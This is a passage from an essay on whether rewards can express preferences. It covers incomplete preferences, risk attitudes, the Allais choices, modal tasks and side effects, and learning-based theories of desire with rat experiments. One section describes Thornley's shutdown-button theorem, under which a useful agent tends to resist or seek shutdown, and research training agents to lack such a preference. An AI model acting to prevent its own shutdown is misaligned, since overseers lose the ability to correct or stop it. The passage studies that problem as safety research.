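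Drago and colleagues develop a way to learn from such answers. A person compares two histories and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The score for "better" depends on the sum of the differences in utility across all objectives, and the score for "incomparable" depends on how much those differences vary between objectives. With simple settings, the model gives a probability of about 94% that the person calls Lisbon and Oslo incomparable, and adding 100 euros to the Lisbon salary barely changes it, which reproduces the small-improvement test.

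The fourth answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases makes the fitting problem convex, so a learning algorithm may settle on a solution that isn't the best. Even with unlimited data, their model can't recover everything about the objectives. It always recovers their sum. With two objectives, it recovers each of them except for their labels and the strength of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers. The learner also has to know the number of objectives in advance. These are mathematical results with a small grid-world illustration, and they don't establish how consistently people would use the fourth answer.

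### Agents that lack a preference

Incomplete preferences may also be useful in an artificial agent. Benavoli and colleagues describe a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents with a shutdown button. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

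Benavoli and colleagues respond by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority. Thornley instead proposes an agent that has no preference between earlier and later shutdown, but does have preferences between histories of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The reward for each run depended on the coins collected as a share of the maximum possible for that run length, and it shrank when the agent repeated a length from earlier runs. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing between short and long runs roughly at random.

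The agents kept choosing at random even when one length offered more coins than the other, much as the job seeker stays undecided after the salary increase. This suggests a missing preference, whereas random choice alone could equally be a sign of indifference. Yet the training scored each run with an ordinary number, and these scores rank every series of runs. An agent that can't remember earlier runs has to vary its choices at random to score well. A complete ranking of whole series can therefore produce an agent that, within each run, behaves as if its preferences were incomplete.

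## Preferences about risk and about what remains possible

A reward depends on what does happen, so it is hard to use one to express preferences about what might have happened or what could still happen. Suppose two people each finish the year with 5,000 euros, but one earned it as a salary and the other staked everything on a coin toss and won. Someone who thinks the first person had the better year, because the second could have lost everything, cares about what might have happened. A tenant who leaves a spare key with a neighbour cares about what could still happen, even if they never lock themselves out.

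### A certain 5 or a chance of 11

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 5 and a fair coin toss that returns 11 or 0. The coin toss has an expected return of 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. Skalse and Abate point out that one might prefer the certain 5.

Economists usually model such caution with a *concave* utility function, which rises more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the return, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the coin toss has an expected utility of half of √11, or 1.66. The question for reinforcement learning is whether some second Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of the original return.

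If an agent's utility is the square root of its return, no second Markov reward has returns that always equal that utility. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and there are two kinds of step, x with a reward of 8 and y with a reward of 0. Doing x forever has a return of 16, doing y forever has a return of 0, and doing x once and then y forever has a return of 8. The second reward would need returns of 4, 0 and √8, or about 2.83. But under any Markov reward with this discount factor, the return from doing x once and then y forever is halfway between the other two returns, so it would have to be 2. The same contradiction arises for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and every strictly concave utility.

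Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all infinite histories in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Both rewards therefore lead to the same choices between gambles. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the limit has to be 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. Suppose the discount factor is 0.1, and three kinds of step have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 2 and 3 under another. Both functions put histories in the same order, because the first step at which two histories differ decides which is better. But repeating the middle step forever is better than an even chance of repeating either of the others forever only under the second function.

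The theorem covers all conceivable histories, including many that cannot occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that if the environment branches like a tree and rewards can depend on the final branch, a designer can transform the return in any way. In such a tree, the state reveals the whole history.

### Keeping track of the total

The square-root agent needs to remember how much reward it has collected, because its best choice depends on that total and an ordinary state need not include it. With nothing collected, it refuses the coin toss. If it has already collected 25, the certain 5 leads to a utility of √30, or about 5.48, while the coin toss leads to √25 or √36, which average 5.5, so it should accept.

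Like the hiker's thirst, this is a problem of memory, and the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms. Once the state includes the running total, a reward equal to the increase in utility at each step expresses these preferences exactly. Raising the total from 0 to 11 then earns a reward of 3.32, while raising it from 25 to 36 earns only 1.

One kind of caution doesn't even require the total. Without discounting, let the utility of a return G be 1 − e^(−αG), where a larger α means more caution. For a step with reward r followed by a history h,

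$$u(t \cdot h) = (1 - e^{-\alpha r}) + e^{-\alpha r}\,u(h)$$

This is the form in the Markov Reward Theorem, with e^(−αr) as the discount factor for the step. Skalse and Abate list exponential utility among the objectives that no Markov reward can reproduce, but their result assumes the same discount factor for every step. If the factor can vary between steps and no reward is negative, a Markov reward can express this preference.

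However, wealth then never affects the agent's attitude to a gamble. With α = 0.1, it refuses the coin toss whether it has 0, 25 or a million. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies which objectives *dynamic programming* can optimise exactly in tasks of fixed length without discounting. This method finds the best choice at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. Without a record of the total reward so far, it is exact only for linear and exponential utilities, even if the algorithm predicts the whole distribution of returns.

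### Penalising variance

Another way to discourage risk is to score a policy by its average return minus a penalty times the variance. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then picks 0 or 1 itself. If the two chance results are equally likely, its four deterministic policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
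|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Offset the first result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Copy the first result | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Offsetting lowers the mean by 0.5 and removes a variance of 0.25, so it is preferred once the penalty per unit of variance exceeds 2. It also requires remembering the first result. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and say that adding to the state solves it.

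That is true of the optimal policy in this environment, since a reward that depends on both results can make offsetting best. But even with memory, a reward can't express the whole preference, because the score also violates independence. With a penalty of 3, a certain 2 is better than a certain 1. If each is mixed equally with a certain 1, the order reverses, because the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. These mixtures are the first two policies in the table.

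The violation occurs even within this one environment. Suppose the agent always picks 1 after a 0, and after a 1 picks 1 again two thirds of the time. This policy is a mixture of always picking 1 and offsetting, but its score of 0.67 is lower than either of theirs. Under an expected reward, a mixture can never be worse than both of its parts.

The right choice also depends on how likely the earlier outcomes were. If the first 1 had a probability of 0.5, the agent should follow it with 0. If it had a probability of 0.9, the agent should follow it with 1, because a total of 2 is then the normal result and a total of 1 creates the variance. The two histories are identical, so the agent can't tell from its history which case it is in.

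A designer who knows the probabilities can still find a reward with the right optimal policy. If G has mean m under the best policy, that policy also maximises the expected value of G − 3(G − m)². Since m is 1 in the first case and 1.9 in the second, the designer needs a different reward for each.

This score also may not describe sensible caution. With a penalty of 3, a free ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing scores −0.25, so the agent would rather have nothing for certain. An agent with a concave utility that rises with the total would never turn down the ticket.

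### The Allais choices

People violate independence in a less peculiar way. The economist Maurice Allais published a famous example in 1953, which *Decision Theory in an Algebraic Setting* (2016) gives with these payoffs in dollars:

| Option | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| B | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

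Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Within each pair, the options differ only in the first two columns, and in those columns A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same pattern in 1979 with smaller prizes. Most people preferred 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 u(4,000), and the second implies that it is smaller. No utility function for money fits both choices, however concave it is. A reward that depends on the history can't fit them either if the histories record only the winnings, because it just assigns a utility to each history.

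People disagree about whether these choices are mistakes. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow were among those who made them when Allais presented the problem in 1952. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built a theory of rational choice on a similar axiom, laid the options out as numbered lottery tickets and corrected his preference. *On rereading Savage* takes this as evidence that axioms can guide people who choose badly. *Decision Theory in an Algebraic Setting* reports that people commonly defend the choices on the grounds that option A removes chance altogether, so choosing it is a different kind of decision from choosing between two risks.

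### Counting what might have been

One response is to count what would have happened under other choices as part of the outcome. A person who picks B and gets nothing has missed a guaranteed 500,000, and may feel worse than someone who got nothing from D. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that the four classical axioms hold for such preferences if each outcome lists the choice made and the results of every available choice. The same preferences can violate the axioms if outcomes list only what happened.

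They apply this to the 3,000 and 4,000 dollar gambles with a formula for regret that David Bell proposed in 1982. For a result y when the other option would have given z, the utility is

$$y + 1 - e^{-\lambda(y - z)}$$

With λ = 0.003, this reproduces both majority choices, but the regret involved is very large. Getting nothing when one could have had 3,000 dollars is as bad as losing about 8,100, and missing 4,000 is as bad as losing about 163,000.

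The explanation also assumes that the two lotteries are drawn independently. Savage's numbered tickets, which remove the inconsistency, also remove the regret the explanation relies on. In the Allais table, one draw settles both options, and both pay the same in the last column, so nobody whose ticket falls there has anything to regret. The first two columns, including any regret, are identical in both pairs, so regret gives no reason to choose A and D together.

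Ethical judgments can also depend on what would have happened under a different choice. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object that such asymmetries can lead to absurd choices. They imagine someone who must play Russian roulette with either a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. The utility is 1 for surviving the first game when the second would have killed them, 0.5 for surviving the second when the first would have killed them, and 0 otherwise. If the results are independent, the expected utilities are 5/42 and 3/42, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the more dangerous game. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge who can release someone or impose bail, if the judge minds causing harm through coercion more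 than failing to prevent a crime. They defend the utility function as coherent, but leave the person choosing to decide where it is appropriate.

Regret and harm are hard in practice to put into a reward, because whoever gives the reward sees how the treated patient fared but not how the same patient would have fared untreated. Even a large trial usually shows only how often each treatment works, which doesn't determine how many patients the drug killed who would otherwise have lived.

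### Optimising the distribution of returns

One can give the agent an objective for the whole distribution of returns instead of looking for a reward that produces caution. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) does this by including in the state a running total of rewards, called the *stock*. The algorithm predicts the full distribution of future returns for each action, adds the stock to those returns, and picks the action whose resulting distribution scores best on the objective.

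The starting stock can set how much reward an agent tries to collect. Suppose each apple adds 1 to the stock and the objective is to finish as close to zero as possible. The agent collects three apples and stops if it starts at −3, or two if it starts at −2. Abel and Ho mention this work as a way to express goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also establish when an ordinary reward can replace the objective. With the stock in the state, the objective must be an expected utility. Without discounting, the reward is again the increase in utility, so each of the first three apples gives a reward of 1 and each further apple gives −1. With discounting, multiplying all returns by the discount factor must also leave the objective's ranking unchanged.

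They argue that stating the objective first is easier than inventing rewards directly. To show what can go wrong, they cite a 2023 review of published reward functions for self-driving cars by Bradley Knox and colleagues. The reviewers estimate that even the most cautious of these functions would favour driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

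*Conditional value at risk*, a popular objective in finance, is the average return in the worst x% of cases. At 50%, the coin toss for 11 or 0 scores 0 and the certain 5 scores 5. This objective violates independence, because mixing two options equally with the same third option can reverse their ranking. For example, a certain 0 scores higher than an even chance of −1 or 2, which scores −1. But after each is mixed equally with a certain 2, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

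The algorithm can't optimise this score directly, but a method that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011 does so indirectly. It chooses a threshold and minimises the expected amount by which the return falls below it, which is equivalent to maximising an ordinary expected utility. With the right threshold, the resulting policy also has the best conditional value at risk. That threshold depends on the returns available in the environment, as the mean does in the variance example. Minimising the shortfall therefore finds the optimal policy but doesn't reproduce conditional value at risk's ranking of the other policies.

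Ávila Pires and colleagues tested these ideas with neural networks on four-by-four grids. In one grid, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. With target returns of 7, 5 and 3, it achieved averages of 6.95, 4.98 and 3.00. Another grid had a safe exit with a reward of 1 and a risky exit with a reward of 3, surrounded by cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent took the safe exit when its objective counted only the worst outcomes, and took the risky exit more often as the objective counted a larger share of outcomes. Sometimes it reached neither exit, because errors in its predictions had produced a threshold that made every action look equally good.

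No reward can express one of their objectives, even when the state includes the stock. This objective gives 1 to a policy that is certain to avoid a negative return and 0 to every other policy, so any chance of a loss is as bad as any other. This violates independence, because mixing two unequal options with a certain loss makes them equal. But mixing never reverses a preference, so the objective satisfies the weaker condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. The algorithm can therefore optimise it in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

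### Always being able to return

Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it depends on what is possible. "Nothing can travel faster than light" is a stronger claim than "nothing travels faster than light", because it is about what could happen as well as what does. Similarly, an instruction always to be *able* to return to the start differs from an instruction to return, since an agent can obey it without ever going back. Linear temporal logic can't express the instruction to remain able to return, because its formulas describe only what occurs in a run.

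Someone might want a robot to leave a hallway and water a plant in the next room, but only if it can always get back. In one house the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot should water the plant in the first house and stay in the hallway in the second. But the policy "go in, water the plant and stay there" produces the same history in both houses, and so does "stay in the hallway". A reward that depends only on the history, even the whole history, gives each policy the same value in both houses, so it can't favor watering the plant in one and staying in the hallway in the other.

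Formally, a modal reward depends on the state, the action and the *transition function*, which specifies how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies the same way. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function doesn't affect the rankings.

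The proof is two lines long. For a known house, a designer can work out which rooms allow a return and write the answers into an ordinary reward. The second half follows from the definition of a modal reward that makes no difference. How much the theorem matters therefore depends on whether designers need one reward for many environments.

Modal tasks also fall outside the framework of Bowling and colleagues here, because goals in that framework make no reference to the environment, but the owner's preference is between histories in a particular house. If the robot can see the lock, however, the lock becomes part of the history, and an ordinary reward can penalise entering a room with a door that locks.

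### Computing the reward from a model

A designer might reply that one reward per environment is enough, because a computer can produce it. Given a model of the house, a program marks the hallway, then repeatedly marks every state from which some action leads to a marked state, until there are no more to mark. Any state left unmarked gets a penalty. For a grid of a few hundred cells, this takes a fraction of a second.

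Skalse and Abate anticipate this reply. They argue that building the reward takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge, whereas the point of reinforcement learning is to pursue tasks in unknown environments. They add that a method which needs a model is arguably not reinforcement learning. This last claim is too strong, since many reinforcement learning agents learn a model and plan with it. The objection about the amount of work is also weak where a program can do that work.

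Their point about unknown environments is stronger. If the robot's model wrongly has the door opening from both sides, the computed reward contains no penalty for going in, and the robot locks itself in while scoring perfectly. Making this reply also means conceding the theorem, because what stays the same from house to house is the program that computes a reward from a model, and that program is a modal reward.

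Skalse and Abate sketch a method that doesn't need a model of the environment in advance. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could do at a second task, returning to the start. Its reward for each step of the main task shrinks towards zero if the step leads to a state from which it has little prospect of returning. A similar method can keep an agent away from danger. If the second task earns 1 for entering an unsafe state and has a discount factor of 0.7, a state one step from danger has a value of 1, a state two steps away 0.7, and a state three steps away 0.49. The agent subtracts this value from its reward. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge to an optimal policy in small environments, but they did not implement it.

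At each step, such an agent still receives a single number and maximises the expected sum, so the method fits a loose reading of the reward hypothesis. But the numbers change as the agent's estimates improve, and early estimates may be wrong. An agent may have to go through a door to discover that it locks. That does little harm in a simulation that someone can restart, but much more in a real house.

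### Avoiding side effects

Skalse and Abate suggest that modal tasks can make behaviour safer when a simulation or a reward is inaccurate. A robot trained to avoid falling off a simulated cliff may walk along the edge, where a small error in the simulation can make a real robot fall. Training it to avoid places from which it could quickly fall keeps it further from the edge and so gives it a margin for error.

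They see research on side effects the same way. A robot sent to fetch coffee may knock over a vase because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, but can penalise it for making situations unreachable, such as those with an intact vase. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in 2018.

Requiring that the agent always be able to return to its starting state would often be too strict. In the fruit-tree problem, the fruit ripens regardless of what the robot does, so no policy lets the robot return to the state where the fruit is unripe. Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalize the agent for losing access to states it could have reached by doing nothing. Waiting for the fruit to ripen incurs no penalty, but picking it counts as a side effect, so the reward for picking must be large enough to outweigh the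 penalty.

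## Whether a desire is a kind of reward

A desire, unlike a preference, need not involve ranking options. Some philosophers nonetheless think that desire and reward are closely connected, because the brain has a system that learns from reward, and desires may be states of that system. This is a claim about what desires are, so theorems about rankings can't settle it.

### Action, pleasure and goodness

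Suppose Nora wants tea. She will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and consider it a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which uses this example.

The most widely held theory of desire is *action-based*. It holds that to desire that p, where p is any state of affairs, is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. Dennis Stampe objected that a nervous tennis player's belief that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may make them serve that way, even though they don't want a double fault. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats another objection from Warren Quinn, who imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it.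 The man is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on.

On a *pleasure-based* theory, to desire that p is to be disposed to feel pleasure when p seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't. This theory gives the right answer about the radios. Galen Strawson adds that we can imagine creatures that feel pleasure but have no disposition to act, and that these creatures would still seem to have desires. However, Nora may enjoy her tea partly because she wanted it, in which case the wanting must be something other than the enjoyment.

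*Good-based* theories hold that desiring something is believing that it is good, or having it appear good. They explain why judging that you ought to go to a school meeting can be enough to make you go. But rats presumably want to get away from cats, and they probably don't represent anything as good.

### Desire as what drives learning

In 1988 Fred Dretske proposed that an animal's desires determine which outcomes it learns from. Timothy Schroeder turned this into a full theory in 2004, on which to desire that p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly defended a version in 2014. On their view, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. A reward here is whatever triggers this kind of learning. In their example, Juan is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If the smile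 makes his brain release a learning signal that strengthens the step, he wanted the smile or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval.

The learning signal is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between how things turn out and how the brain expected them to turn out. Pober describes a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys could get apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, an idealised version of the signal looks like this:

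| Event | Signal in early trials | Signal after training |
|---|---|---|
| The light blinks | 0 | 1 |
| The juice arrives | 1 | 0 |

At first the juice surprises the monkey. Later the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, and the juice confirms it. The monkeys' dopamine neurons followed this pattern, responding at first to the juice and later to the light.

In reinforcement learning terms, a desire on Schroeder's theory is more like an entry in the reward function than like a reward, because rewards come and go, while whatever makes juice rewarding for the monkey is still there when the monkey is asleep.

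The main argument for the theory compares desire to water. Chemists examined the stuff in rivers and wells and discovered that it was H₂O, which nobody could have learned from the meaning of the word. Schroeder likewise looks for whatever in the brain causes the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention that people associate with desire, and finds one common cause, the system that releases dopamine. Carolyn Morillo had identified the same system in 1990, but held that its activity simply is pleasure. Schroeder replies that pleasure is only one of its effects. The evidence seems to favour Schroeder here, since rats that have lost the system can apparently still enjoy tastes. Schroeder thinks the system's output amounts to learning.

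Under this theory, the man with the radios doesn't have a desire, because a disposition to act isn't enough. The theory also explains why a sleepy parent may do less for a child without caring less. The strength of a desire depends on how strongly it drives learning, so tiredness can weaken the desire's effect on action without weakening the desire itself.

But if one system causes action, pleasure and learning, that is a reason to look for desires there, not to regard learning as their essential effect. The argument also oversimplifies the neuroscience. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that dopamine also signals novelty and uncertainty, and that 14% of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unpleasant stimuli.

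### Predicted reward instead of received reward

Pober uses two cases to suggest that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the right system but the wrong state of it. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. Decades later, his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge had wanted frog legs all along, or at least something that frog legs provide, and Homer hadn't wanted the chocolate. It is more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire at dinner, and that Homer wanted the chocolate and was disappointed.

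Pober therefore identifies a desire with the brain's prediction that something will be rewarding. This prediction can differ from what the person believes, and it shows in reactions such as Homer's watering mouth. On this view, desire corresponds to the estimate of value rather than to the reward function.

Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire makes people try to get things, so it has to be active before they have them. The brain's response to a reward comes too late, whereas the prediction is active as soon as the light blinks. This is a good argument that the prediction is the immediate cause of action. It is less clear that the prediction is the desire, because a lasting tendency to find juice rewarding also contributes to the action by having trained the prediction earlier.

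Arpaly and Schroeder considered the view that desires are predictions of reward and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, for example that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If the morning is grey, a person should drop the belief, but they should act on the desire if they have a weather machine. On Pober's account, whether a state is a desire depends on how the person should use it, so a prediction of reward could be a desire.

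The disagreement has consequences for blame. Addictive drugs make the brain overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be. Arpaly and Schroeder infer that addicts' motivation to take the drug exceeds their desire for it, and that this makes them less blameworthy. If desires are predictions of reward, the excess motivation is also desire, and this argument for blaming addicts less fails.

### Objections to the learning-based theory

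According to the review of Schroeder's book, his theory equivocates between two senses of "reward". In psychology, a reward is anything that reinforces behaviour, whether or not the animal notices. In ordinary speech, it is something given for merit or effort, and usually something one wants. As reconstructed in the review, Schroeder's reasoning is that the theory of reinforcement learning reveals what reward is, that a reward consists in being given something one desires, and that the theory therefore reveals what desire is too. The first premise is about reinforcement and the second is about rewards in the ordinary sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. I don't defend that argument, but the objection doesn't affect the argument from a common cause, which can be stated without the word "reward".

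A second objection is that the theory implies that a creature could have desires without being able to act or feel. Such a creature could want sunny days as long as its representations of them drove its learning, even if sunshine didn't please it, clouds didn't bother it and it had no urge to do anything about the weather. Defenders reply that discovering what desire is may show that desire and its familiar signs don't always occur together. The opposite case seems harder to defend. Suppose a brain injury stops someone from learning through reward, but they still make tea when they feel like it, enjoy it and miss it when it runs out. The theory implies that they no longer want tea, and it is hard to see what discovery about the brain could make that convincing.

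Neither objection depends on what the creature finds rewarding or how it came to find that rewarding. Some reward accounts make the strong assumptions that what rewards a creature never changes and that the creature learns what to want only from past rewards. Other accounts let what is rewarding vary with the creature's body or circumstances. The hard cases below affect the two kinds of account differently.

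### Desires that no action can serve

People sometimes wish they had never been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. Schroeder used such cases to argue against action-based theories of desire. Defenders reply that these are wishes rather than desires, or that people are disposed to act on them but are too sensible to do so.

A reward function can include the applicant's desire for a favourable decision from the committee, but the desire then has no effect on what the applicant should do. Suppose a favourable decision earns 10 and has a 60% chance whatever the applicant does. This adds 6 to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If a reward function means only the ranking of policies it produces, as Abel and Ho propose for goals, including the desire adds nothing to its meaning. The learning-based theory accounts for the desire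 better, because a letter of acceptance can set off the applicant's learning signal even though nothing they did affected the decision. So the example refutes only the idea that a desire is a ranking of policies. A desire could still be a kind of reward, even a fixed one.

Wishing never to have been born is harder for reward accounts to accommodate. No experience could show someone that they had never been born, so nothing could reward them for it and no cue could predict such a reward. Pober's theory seems to imply that this isn't a desire. Schroeder could say that the thought would drive learning if the person's brain ever registered it as true, but it is unclear what that would involve. If this is a real desire, it counts against every reward account. Calling it a mere wish avoids the problem, but defenders of action-based theories can also call it that.

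### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the pull that it or a cue for it exerts. The two usually go together. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* describes their account of addiction, in which repeated use makes the dopamine system hypersensitive to a drug and its cues, which strengthens the "wanting". Robinson and Berridge put the word in quotation marks because this pull, unlike wanting in the ordinary sense, need not involve a conscious goal. A smoker may feel drawn to a cigarette they will hardly enjoy, while sincerely wanting not to smoke.

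If the smoker's pull is a desire, this refutes the view that desire is a response to pleasure. It doesn't refute either the view that desire is what drives learning or the view that desire is predicted reward, because neither identifies reward with pleasure. Pober can say that the smoker's brain predicts too much reward, but acknowledges that Berridge interprets the findings differently and doesn't think these brain structures compute expected and received reward. Deciding between the two interpretations requires a case in which an animal wants something even though everything it has learned predicts that the thing will be bad.

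### Rats and Dead Sea salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, created such a case. (This is Mike Robinson, not Berridge's co-author on addiction.) They placed twelve rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, after which a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall, and to approach and nibble the sugar lever.

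After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the third lever. More than 80% of the rats made the licking movements that rats make when something tastes good.

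The rats tasted the salt again only after this. They showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many signs of disgust. That night they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml normally. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since.

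An estimate of value based only on past rewards can't explain this. Every squirt had been disgusting, so the lever's learned value was negative, and nothing happened before the test that could have raised it. Nor could the rats have learned that salt is good when sodium is low, because their sodium had never been low. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the brain recalculates the value of a cue each time the animal meets it:

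$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is what the animal has learned about the cue, and κ depends on the current state of its brain and body. In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and no later reward follows, raising κ to 20 changes the result to about +1. The sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ has to apply to salt in particular rather than increase eagerness in general.

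### Reward that depends on the body

The natural reply in defense of reward is that the reward for salt always depended on the body's sodium level. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite by giving a standard learning agent a *drive*, which measures how far its body is from a healthy state. In a simple version, the reward is the reduction in that distance. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a mouthful of salt water adds 4. At a level of 10, the mouthful moves the body 4 away from the ideal and gives a reward of −4. At a level of 4, it reduces the distance from 6 to 2 and gives a reward of +4. Like the hiker's thirst, the sodium level is part of the state.

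Recordings from rats' brains support this. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of dopamine neurons fell below its usual level when rats that had enough sodium tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks in activity higher than those previously seen for sugar.

But a reward that depends on the body explains only why the salt tasted good, not why the rats approached the lever before tasting the salt again. They must have remembered what the lever led to, not just how unpleasant it had been, and evaluated the remembered taste by their current needs. Pober's description of the reward system would need correcting, because in it signals from inside the body affect the calculation of received reward but not the prediction. In these rats, they evidently affected both.

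Rats can't always do this. Byrnes, in *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, compares the result with an experiment in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty rather than hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that inborn circuits make salt valuable when the body lacks it, but respond only to what the brain expects almost immediately. In the salt experiment, the salt came as soon as its lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. This explanation fits a related experiment, in which rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing a lever for food but didn't then open the flap.

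The salt experiment therefore refutes the version of the reward account on which animals learn what to want only from past rewards, but not one on which reward depends on bodily state and the animal can apply it to a remembered outcome. Schroeder could even keep the reward fixed by saying that the rats always wanted a healthy sodium level and wanted salt only as a means to it. The review of Schroeder's book objects to the same move about food. A hungry child reaching for a bread roll wants the roll, and it is a stretch to say that all the child wants for its own sake is a certain level of blood sugar.

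### A goal invented a moment ago

Gareth Wild set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park, a goal that bodily needs can't explain. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) mention him in *Goals as reward-producing programs* as an example of how freely people make up goals. To collect more invented goals, they showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a score. They translated the 98 games by hand into short computer programs, each of which takes a record of what a player did and returns a score.

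In one game, for instance, players put a bin on the bed with a dog bed beside it and threw balls at either of them. Because the programs include relations such as "then" and "until", their scores can depend on the order of events, like the rewards from a reward machine. The programs also share many parts. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, though half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People seem to build new goals mostly from familiar pieces, which helps to explain how they do it so quickly.

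Davidson and colleagues also wrote a program that generates new games, and they had 100 people rate some of them alongside the originals. Generated games that resembled human ones in their general features were rated similarly to them on all seven questions, including how fun and how human-like they were. Those with features unlike the human games' seemed less human-like and were harder to understand.

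This shows that people can invent a reward function on the spot, but not that every invented goal is a reward function, because the participants had to propose something with a score. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, themselves doubt that maximising future reward is an adequate definition of a goal for agents that set their own tasks. A person can also write the rules of a game without wanting to win it.

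### Choosing one's own reward

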